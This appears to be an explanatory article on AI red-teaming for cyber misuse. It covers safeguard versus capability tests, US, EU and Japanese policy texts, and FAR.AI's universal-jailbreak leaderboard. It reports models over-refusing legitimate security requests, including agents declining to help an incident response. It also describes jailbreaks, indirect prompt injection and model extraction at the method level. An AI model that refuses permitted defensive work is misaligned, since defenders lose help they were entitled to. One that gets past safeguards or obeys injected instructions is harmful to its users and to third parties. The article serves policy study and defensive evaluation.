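# The scope of AI red-teaming: testing whether a model's safeguards can be bypassed and whether the model helps cyberattackers

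## Two kinds of test and what each one measures

AI red-teaming is structured testing in which people or other AI models act as an adversary towards an AI system to find its flaws before a real adversary does. When the concern is cyberattacks, people often use the term for two different kinds of test. In one, testers try to bypass the model's safeguards, meaning everything the developer has put around the model to stop misuse. In the other, testers switch the safeguards off and see how much hacking the model can do. They can learn very little about one from the results of the other. After a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the line between red-teaming and capability elicitation, which means drawing out the best a model can do, was "particularly unclear".

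### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red team" goes back to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it from there to the RAND Corporation, a think tank whose Cold War simulations for the US government set a red team, representing the Soviet Union, against a blue one. The US military was using "red team" as a formal term by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. Red-teamers in that field are skilled hackers who try to break into a particular target with its owner's consent.

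The term came into regular use for language models in 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) described an automated version, in which one model wrote test questions for another and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) picked out tens of thousands of offensive replies. The same year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) reported a manual version from the AI company Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They paid 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant, try to make it say harmful things, and rate their own success from 0 to 4. They published the resulting 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from about 50 of the workers.

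In these early exercises, the harm was mostly the text itself, such as an insult or a leaked phone number. When a model can write working attack code, testers have to look for something different, because the damage happens on a victim's computer and depends on the quality of the code. The borrowed term "red-teaming" also became ambiguous, because a language model can be the system under attack or the attacker's tool.

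### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A developer can try to stop misuse at several points. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from the US standards agency, begins with training, when the developer can filter dangerous material out of the data and teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Once the model is trained, the developer can add classifiers that scan requests and answers and block the harmful ones. A developer that offers its model over the internet can monitor each customer's use over weeks and ban suspicious customers. It can also reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted users, or release a model to defenders before everyone else.

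The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by what they do. System safeguards stop people with access to the model from getting harmful help from it. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from reaching the model. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards working as attackers learn.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks unblock only a single behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that unblocks most harmful requests in a whole domain. It worries developers much more, because thousands of people can copy it once one person finds it. A jailbreak that defeats the refusal training may still be caught by a classifier, and one that gets past the classifier may still get the attacker's account banned a day later. Testing only the bare model will therefore make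 the safeguards look weaker than testing the product that customers use.

Most of these layers don't apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The user runs the model on their own machine, so there is no account to ban and no classifier unless the user installs one. Further training can also weaken the model's refusals. NIST notes that once the weights are widely available, a developer has very few ways to take them back.

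### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the tools already available, which are the baseline. The UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) gave internet search as its example of a baseline. NIST also includes existing AI models in the baseline.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio:

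U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

If people with ordinary tools complete two tasks in ten and people with the model complete six, U is 3. If people without the model complete none and people with it complete some, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a capability that is new to the user. The ratio can mislead because it doesn't show the absolute gain. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a U of 5, while a rise from 60% to 90% gives only 1.5, even though the 30 extra points may well mean more successful attacks.

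NIST separates uplift into automation (the same attacker makes more attempts), attainment (more of the attempts succeed) and accessibility (more people are able to try). In its worked example of automation, a model takes over a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. The attacker can then do in 80 hours what used to take 100, and so can mount 25% more attacks in the same period. NIST adds that real effects will seldom be this neat, because each extra target may be harder to break into than the last, or attacks that take less time may draw in new attackers.

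Measuring uplift requires a comparison group working without the model. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, reports on red-teaming rarely include one. The exercise usually ends as soon as harmful content appears, and nobody checks whether a person could have used that content or found it with a search engine.

### Dual use

A capability is dual use when both defenders and attackers can use it. NIST expects most cybersecurity capabilities to be dual use in some sense. For example, both fixing a vulnerability and exploiting it require finding it first. Biology and chemistry also have dual-use knowledge, but NIST identifies some tasks in those fields, such as preparing a harmful agent for release, as having very few legitimate uses, so a developer can block them and inconvenience almost nobody.

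*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities. The request may be worded the same whether the user owns the code or stole it. The user's stated purpose helps little, because an attacker can state any purpose. Linder and colleagues found three leading models that refused one request and complied with another for identical actions when only the introduction differed. They propose that developers judge the technical content instead: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how bad that attack could be, and how often honest users make such requests.

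Experts disagree about where the line between safe and risky requests falls. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, built a test from 430 pieces of vulnerable software. For each one, they asked models to explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real) and write an exploit (a working attack). They treated explanations as safe and exploits as risky. Proofs of concept lie in between, so three security experts graded each on a four-step scale by how much work it would take to turn it into an attack. Two experts gave the same grade only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed on whether a request was safe or risky 82.4% of the time.

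The models were no better at separating risky requests from safe ones. Five of the seven closed models tested (models that customers can reach only through the developer) refused every risky request, but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. Refusing safe requests can also harm defenders. Saebo and colleagues recount that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was responding to a break-in in July 2026, leading AI agents refused to help with critical parts of the defence, so the company switched to open-weight models that it ran itself.

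A count of successful jailbreaks is incomplete without a measure of how useful the model is for legitimate security work. A model that refused every question about security would have no successful jailbreaks, but it would be useless to the people who protect hospitals and banks.

### The questions and the tests that answer them

A safeguard test measures whether an attacker can get past a model's safeguards, and a capability test measures whether the model would help an attacker who did. NIST treats them as separate practices, and they require nearly opposite conditions. In a capability test, the testers make the model as cooperative as they can. They give it software tools, tune the instructions, perhaps train it further, and usually remove the safeguards, because when a guarded model fails at a hacking task, nobody can tell whether it lacked the ability or refused. In a safeguard test,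 the testers leave all the safeguards on, as they would be for a customer, and the red team needs the time, money and skill of the attackers it stands in for. CSET suggests that safeguard tests should always include an unguarded version of the same model, so that the difference between the two versions shows what the safeguards contributed.

Both tests tend to err by making a model look safer than it is. Poor elicitation makes the model look less capable than it is, and a red team that gives up early makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a red team which finds no risks has not shown that the risks are low, particularly if it had limited access or resources. In either test, a success is solid evidence, but how much a failure shows depends on how hard the testers tried.

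"AI red-teaming" often also refers to testing the security of the developer's own computers and of the products that companies build on the model. NIST distinguishes unauthorised use, where a customer with a legitimate account jailbreaks the model, from unauthorised access, where an intruder breaks in and takes something. Unauthorised access can also defeat the safeguards against misuse, because a thief who copies the weights has the model without its classifiers or account controls, however strong those were.

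Attackers have another method of attack when the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through tools, for instance by reading email, running code or making purchases. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent carries them out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes testers as looking for harmful text from a language model and harmful action from an agent. A successful jailbreak endangers a third party whom the user wants to attack, whereas a hijacked agent usually harms its own user.

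| Test | What is under test | Who plays the adversary | Safeguards | A bad result | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard test | Refusal training, classifiers, account controls, monitoring | Testers posing as malicious users, or an automated attacker | On | The model gives help that it should have withheld | Attack success rate, or the time or money needed to find a universal jailbreak |
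| Capability test | The model's best hacking performance | The model, working against practice targets | Usually off | The model completes attacks that would matter in the real world | Share of tasks solved |
| Uplift trial | People working with the model | Volunteers with an attacker's task | Varies | People with the model clearly outdo people with other tools | Ratio or difference between the groups |
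| Agent hijacking test | An agent and the tools it controls | Testers who plant instructions in what the agent reads | On | The agent takes a harmful action that its user never wanted | Share of attempts that succeed |
| Penetration test | The developer's networks and stored weights | Hired hackers | Ordinary computer security, on | An intruder reaches the weights or internal systems | Usually a list of flaws, with no single figure |

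The attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the blocked behaviour, needs the most care of any number in the table, even though it looks the most solid. It depends on which requests the testers tried, how many attempts they allowed themselves and what they counted as success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates can count as measurements of a system's safety. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead gives the cost in money of finding a universal jailbreak for each model and domain, or a minimum cost where the search found none.

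### Four imaginary models

Suppose four developers each have a model to release. In capability tests, Models A and B break into a practice network in eight attempts out of ten, and Models C and D never succeed. In safeguard tests, a red team gets past the safeguards of A and C in an afternoon but finds no way past those of B and D in two months.

A is much more dangerous than C, because an attacker who jailbreaks A gets competent help, while attacks made with C's help fail. The safeguard results alone would rank the two as equally dangerous. The capability results alone would group A with B, although a criminal with an ordinary account can use A today and gets only refusals from B. D looks safest on both tests, but its strong safeguards have little dangerous capability to block, and they may do more harm than good if they also turn away network administrators.

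B and C are harder to rank. B is safe as long as its safeguards hold and nobody steals the weights, but if either condition fails, it immediately becomes as dangerous as A. C is safe until it becomes capable enough to help attackers, which can also happen after release because outsiders will keep building better tools around the model after any test ends. B's developer should spend its money on monitoring and guarding the weights, and C's developer should spend it on repeating the capability test.

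If anyone could download a free model that also breaks into the practice network eight times in ten, A's uplift over that baseline would be close to zero, even though its results on both tests would be unchanged. Its developer could fairly argue that withdrawing A would barely hinder attackers. But if every developer uses its rivals' latest models as the baseline, each release can show almost no uplift while the tools available to attackers steadily improve.

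## What official texts and surveys count as AI red-teaming

Since 2023, governments have written AI red-teaming into orders, laws and guidelines without agreeing on which tests the term covers. Some of these texts require developers to attack a model's safeguards, while others require a test of how well the model can hack. A company could therefore red-team a model thoroughly under one definition and do little of the testing that another covers.

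### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under this definition, dedicated teams usually do the testing, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse.

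Misuse is an odd item in that list because writing excellent attack code, unlike insulting a customer, is not a malfunction. The model has done what the user wanted, and the danger depends on who the user is. By counting the risk of misuse as a flaw, the order put tests of hacking ability under the same heading as tests for bad behaviour.

Its reporting rules made this explicit. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the Department of Commerce how they protected the models' weights and how the models did in red-team tests based on guidelines that NIST had yet to write. Until the guidelines existed, the companies had to hand over any red-team results they already had on certain dangers. One of these was "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits", which is a capability. The interim rule had a large gap, because a company that had chosen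 not to run such tests had no results to report.

The rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that perform very well at tasks threatening security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One such task was automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. As a stopgap, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model qualified as dual-use even if its developer had added technical safeguards against the dangerous uses, and the same is true in the glossary that NIST later wrote for its own guidelines. This makes sense for a rule that determines which models get a closer look, because a developer could otherwise escape scrutiny by pointing to untested safeguards.

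President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duties. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, describes a shift in federal policy since then from AI safety (such as giving models human values) to AI security (such as protecting AI from cyberattacks).

### The three practices in NIST's draft

Five days before the revocation, NIST's US AI Safety Institute published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). Biden's order had required NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, and this draft was part of NIST's response. It was longer than the first draft, from July 2024. According to NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts had commented, and the institute had added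 appendices on measuring misuse risk, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons.

The draft splits the order's single idea of red-teaming into separate practices. Under Practice 4.1, developers should measure the model's capabilities on tasks that matter for misuse, during and after training and again once the model is part of a product. Practice 4.2, "Red-team safeguards", covers attempts to get past the protections around the model. Practice 3.1 concerns intruders, and in it NIST suggests that developers consider testing their own systems with cybersecurity red teams and penetration tests.

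The word "red-team" appears in Practices 3.1 and 4.2 but not in 4.1. In October 2023 the US government called a test of exploit-writing "red-team testing", but less than fifteen months later the guidelines written under the same order used the term only for attacks on the safeguards and on the developer's security. The draft's glossary still repeats the order's broad definition, which includes the risks of misuse, so a developer who reads only the glossary could call a hacking benchmark red-teaming.

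The practices also call for different records. For a capability test, NIST wants a list of the tasks, the results and enough detail about the method for someone else to repeat it. For a safeguard test, it wants to know who was on the red team, what their goal was, and how much time, money and access they had. The records differ because another laboratory can rerun a set of hacking tasks and expect roughly the same score, while a second red team may find a bypass that the first one missed. A reader therefore needs to know who the attackers were to judge what their failure to find a bypass shows.

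The draft also recommends that developers periodically red-team the systems that monitor for misuse after release. Without such tests, nobody knows how often those systems would flag a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals.

### Unauthorised access and unauthorised use

Practice 3.1 deals with unauthorised access and Practice 4.2 mostly with unauthorised use. NIST explains the difference in a footnote. Unauthorised access is when an intruder gets in without permission, and unauthorised use is when someone misuses access that the developer granted, such as a customer who jailbreaks the model.

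Some attacks count as both unauthorised use and unauthorised access. In an extraction attack, someone with an ordinary account sends the model many requests and uses the answers to build a copy. This is unauthorised use under the footnote, because the attacker had permission to use the service. But the glossary's fuller definition of unauthorised access includes obtaining, without permission, any information that substantially helps someone recreate a model. The draft also lists extraction attacks among the threats that security staff should guard against. A red team that tests only refusals and a penetration team that tests only networks could therefore each leave extraction to the other.

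Agent hijacking fits neither description well. An attacker who hides instructions in an email has no account with the developer and steals no weights, and the person whose account the agent uses has done nothing wrong. The draft concerns deliberate misuse of a model to harm public safety. None of its practices is about protecting an agent's user from a third party, so a developer could follow all three without testing for hijacking.

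### What became of the draft

NIST stopped taking comments on its misuse-risk guidelines on 15 March 2025 and has not issued a final version. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists their status since that date as "processing consultation" in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. The order that commissioned the guidelines had already been revoked when comments closed, and in June 2025 the administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

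CAISI has since drafted its own guidelines, NIST AI 800-2, which it introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. They cover tests that a computer can run and score. Such tests suit much of Practice 4.1, but they are a poor substitute for the skilled and persistent attackers described in Practice 4.2. The most careful US text on how the tests differ is therefore still an unfinished, voluntary draft.

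### The European, Japanese and international texts

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets special duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including "adversarial testing", to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act does not define adversarial testing, but an annex on technical documentation gives red-teaming as an example of it, and the preamble mentions offensive cyber capabilities as a source of systemic risk. Together, these passages could cover either kind of test. Article 55 also requires the developer to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on, but does not name any test of that security.

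Most of the missing detail is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The chapter names cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies. Signatories also agree to draw out the model's abilities about as well as a realistic attacker could, and to check whether their safeguards withstand jailbreaks and further training meant to remove the safeguards. A separate commitment covers theft of the model's weights. The Code therefore covers both main tests but, like the NIST draft, uses "red-teaming" for only part of the work.

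Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to red-teaming in September 2024 that uses the word more narrowly. Testers take an attacker's point of view to check whether the protections around a product built on a language model work. The attacks described include direct and indirect prompt injection, attempts to extract the system's hidden instructions, data poisoning and copying a model through its answers. An operator who follows the guide will learn a good deal about agent hijacking, but the guide is not designed to measure how much the model would help a criminal attack somebody else.

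International standards bodies are further behind. In 2025, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, which write technical standards for industry worldwide, was drafting a red-teaming specification as Part 7 of its 42119 series on AI testing. Such a specification has no legal force by itself, but regulators and large customers often refer to ISO/IEC texts in their rules and contracts, so the committee's definition may matter more than any national definition.

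### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to complete two tasks, one of which was to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models cross the threshold after consulting several other officials.

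The other task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners, who get the model early partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft had a 90-day window. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

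The order doesn't mention testing safeguards or use the term "red-teaming". Of the four imaginary models described earlier, it would cover A and B, because they can break into a practice network, but not C and D. The difference between A's safeguards, which were bypassed in an afternoon, and B's, which withstood two months of attack, wouldn't matter. The order relies on prosecution to address misuse itself, directing the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

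There is a reasonable case for leaving safeguards out of the threshold. Much of the order is about defence. It provides for a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and for giving rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The models most capable of hacking are also the most useful for that work, whatever their safeguards. A capability threshold also still works when a new jailbreak appears or someone steals the weights. It selects models for a closer look by much the same logic as the definition of a dual-use model in Biden's order.

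The order does not specify what the closer look must cover, though safeguards would normally be tested at that stage. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the order does not expressly give a purpose for the 30 days of access, although press coverage suggested that officials would use them to find and address vulnerabilities before the public release. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses, and warns developers that they may face questions about their red-teaming results. The government could attack the safeguards during those 30 days but is not required to, and it would have less time than Model B's red team, which had two months.

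The scheme can also miss models altogether. According to the Congressional Research Service, big developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House will also exempt open models from the framework. Capability tests are most informative for these models, because few safeguards still work once anybody can download the weights. However, a short period of government access is less useful when the developer is about to make the weights permanently public.

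### The argument over classified benchmarks

The agencies finished the framework around the 1 August deadline. Three days later, the White House went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

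The benchmark and the framework are both secret, but the arguments for secrecy are much stronger for the benchmark. The order makes the benchmark classified, and officials can cite it when they refuse to release the questions. The order does not classify the framework, which sets out how companies join, how the government must protect their models and how partners are chosen. As Axios noted, it also does not require the government to publish the framework.

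One of those arguments is that public questions from a hacking test can end up in the next model's training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. NIST advises developers to avoid this overlap between test and training data. Another argument is that a realistic test might draw on what the NSA knows about unpatched vulnerabilities or foreign hackers' methods, and publishing the test would reveal that knowledge. Even NIST's public draft allows for details so sensitive that a developer should share them only with national security authorities. The White House has defended keeping some aspects of the evaluation secret, according to TechRadar.

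Keeping the threshold secret might only partly prevent developers from tuning their models to score just below it. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so participating companies may learn roughly where the threshold is. The scheme is also voluntary, so a company that wants to avoid designation can decline to take part.

The main drawback of a classified benchmark is that outsiders can't check whether it works. If the NSA tested a dangerous model with poor tools or too little computing time, the model could fall below the threshold, and outside experts would have no way to notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The order spreads the design work across three lead agencies but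 gives the final decision to the NSA director alone. One of the other two agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is also in a weak position to push back. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in outside assessors without publishing the benchmark. The government already funds research centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that have secure buildings and cybersecurity experience. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decisions. The proposal would probably catch technical errors, and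 it shows that outsiders can review a benchmark that stays secret. But the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of Anthropic or OpenAI.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. This relates to the framework itself, which has drawn most of the criticism and for which the case for secrecy is weak. In August 2026, senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of the standards it uses to restrict a model, with a classified annex if necessary, arguing that companies and their customers need to know the rules (U.S. Senate, 2026). The next month, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president in a letter to release the framework (ARI, 2026). Open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview, and Stan (2026) argued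 in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules.

Some critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. In June 2026 the administration had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Claude Fable 5, so a developer might well hesitate to refuse a request for early access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, the lack of a safeguard test matters more. A capability score is good enough for choosing which models to examine, but it is a bad basis for deciding which models the public may use, because it would hold back a well-guarded model as well as an unguarded one.

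Pressure to publish the framework has had little effect. On 1 September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the scheme's legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Two weeks later, the government handed over 132 pages of records. The AI researcher and commentator Gary Marcus received them from the group and posted them on 15 September, describing the framework as only "very partly" revealed (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's list of open questions included which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By early November, the administration had declined to produce key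 documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Another source of public evidence may also have been lost. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 26 June raised reports that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing the findings of its tests on frontier models. Gizmodo named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI's reports could have given outsiders a rough comparison for the classified results. In *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the law firm Cooley contrasts the U.S. approach with the EU's more open one, in which the AI Act's criteria for classifying risk are public.

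### The dispute over the word

Researchers had noticed the confusion before most of these texts were published. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer and colleagues, reviews the research literature and recent cases of red-teaming in the AI industry to see what people did when they said they were red-teaming. The exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, the people and resources involved, and what happened to the results. The purpose was often vague, and there was no common practice for what a company should disclose or fix afterwards.

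Feffer and colleagues accept "red-teaming" as a broad, loose term for ways of finding harm in generative AI, but they say that treating it as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater". They offer questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as what exactly the team will test and who will see the findings. Answering these would clear up most of the confusion between safeguard tests and capability tests, whatever the organisers called them.

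Majumdar and colleagues want to broaden what red teams do. They argue that military red-teaming began as a way of thinking critically about a whole plan, and that AI developers have narrowed it to finding flaws in a single model. They propose keeping the model-level tests and adding "macro-level" red-teaming, in which teams with both technical and social expertise examine the whole system over its life, starting with the decision to build it. For example, a hospital's booking assistant might leak medical records because somebody gave it access to the wrong database, and a test of the model alone would miss this even if the model refused every harmful request.

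In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) propose merging AI red teams with cybersecurity red teams. Cybersecurity teams have formal rules of engagement and long practice at imitating particular adversaries, which AI teams often lack. AI teams know how models fail and that many of those failures have no patch, which changes what a company should do with a finding. The merger would suit companies that run agents, since an attacker may hijack an agent and then use its access to move through an ordinary network.

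Both proposals would make tests more realistic by widening red-teaming from the model to the whole AI system, but they mostly still treat that system as the target. A merged team could spend months attacking a company's AI agent without learning how much the model would help a criminal attack somebody else. Measuring that takes a capability test or an uplift trial.

If "red-teaming" means only attacks on a system and its safeguards, as in NIST's Practice 4.2 and the Japanese guide, a reader knows what a developer did when it reports a red-team exercise, and knows that the model's hacking ability needs a separate test. This is the best argument for the narrow meaning. The broad meaning leaves room for dangers that nobody foresaw, but it also lets a developer meet a general duty to red-team with whichever test is cheapest or makes its model look best. A text can avoid this problem under either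 meaning by naming each test that developers should run, and the texts vary a great deal in how far they do this.

| Text | Attacks on safeguards | Hacking ability | Uplift over existing tools | Agent hijacking | Theft of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Within the definition of red-teaming | Companies had to report any results | No cyber uplift test named | Not named | Companies had to report their protections |
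| EU AI Act (2024) | "Adversarial testing", undefined | Part of evaluating systemic risk | Not named | Not named for general-purpose models | Protection required, no test named |
| Japanese guide (2024) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Copying through the model's answers |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft (2025) | Yes, Practice 4.2 | Yes, Practice 4.1 | Risk compared with existing tools, Practice 1.3 | Not among the practices | Yes, Practice 3.1 |
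| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes | Yes | Uplift studies listed as a method | Not named | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | No | Yes, by classified benchmark | No | No | Protections for models the government has access to, no test named |

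## Attack tests of the safeguards against misuse

The result of a safeguard test, such as a success rate, a price or a number of hours, depends as much on the attackers as on the model. A patient expert with inside information and a casual amateur with a list of old tricks will get very different results against the same safeguards. Most of the work in designing a test is therefore deciding which attackers the testers should represent.

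### Matching the testers to a real attacker

NIST's Practice 4.2 begins with the developer setting a goal in advance. Since a red team can't commit a real crime, it usually works on a stand-in task, such as getting the model to write attack code that nobody will use. NIST wants this task to be at least as easy as the real crime. If skilled testers fail at an easier task, a criminal would probably fail at the crime itself, but failure at a task harder than the crime would show very little.

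The developer should also decide how to measure success before testing begins and give the team an incentive to succeed, because a red team paid by the developer may be content to find nothing. NIST recommends choosing testers who have expertise, are independent and have no conflicting incentives. It also suggests waiving the terms of service and legal liability for testers, who could otherwise be banned or sued for their work.

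Time is harder to match, because a criminal group may have months while a red team often has a week or two. NIST suggests making the team's job easier in other ways, such as giving it more access or splitting the task into pieces. OpenAI did this when the UK's AI Security Institute tested its biological safeguards. It gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policies and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some layers of the safeguards so that the testers could attack the others separately. Criminals don't get that much help, so the hours such a team needs don't predict how long a criminal would need.

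The AI Security Institute treats red-teaming as one part of a longer process. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, then lists the safeguards it plans to use. Next it gathers evidence from red-teaming and automated tests, preferably with outsiders collecting or checking some of it. It also plans regular retests, and only then decides whether the evidence is enough. Writing down the requirement first prevents a common fudge, in which the developer names the attacker after testing and picks one its safeguards happened to stop. For example, finding no jailbreak in two weeks may be enough evidence if the attacker is a curious teenager, but far too little if it is a foreign intelligence service.

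### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The largest public comparison of safeguards across companies is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The test simulates an attacker who has ordinary paid access to the model and a toolkit of known techniques, and who doesn't adapt when an attack fails.

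The testers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state a harmful aim openly. The other half are technical requests whose content is dangerous whatever the user's reason for asking, so a model can't pass just by reacting to harmful-sounding words. Two outside experts reviewed each technical request. They mostly agreed about the cyber requests but were less sure that some of the chemical and explosives requests had no legitimate use.

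FAR.AI then built 1,500 attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A computer assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. Running every attack on every request against every model would have cost too much, so the testers screened the attacks separately for each model and area. To pass, an attack had to work on at least four of eight requests, and then on at least 12 of 24 others. The testers ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the area and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54, or three-quarters, of them.

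| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 |

The red-teamer's experience made a large difference for two of the models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one area, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert had no success with the other two models, and nobody succeeded when FAR.AI tested their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

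Filters on incoming requests may be part of the reason. FAR.AI also sent the 360 requests without any attack, ten times each. Filters in front of Claude Fable 5 rejected every request before the model began to answer, and those in front of GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 81% of the technical cyber requests and 94% of the openly harmful ones. Filters rejected no cyber requests to Gemini or Grok. In biology, where filters did stop most requests to Gemini and Grok, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. But filters can't be the full explanation, because they stopped almost no chemistry requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, and it still withstood the chemistry attacks.

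An automated judge determined which attacks had worked by scoring how fully each answer complied, how relevant it was and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 89%. The judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers, but it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and 11.4% of those in cyber. If the misses were spread evenly, a cyber attack would have to work on about 85% of requests for the judge to record the threshold of 75%. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows. The zeros in the table seem more reliable, because staff read 200 answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found no jailbreaks.

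### The price of a jailbreak

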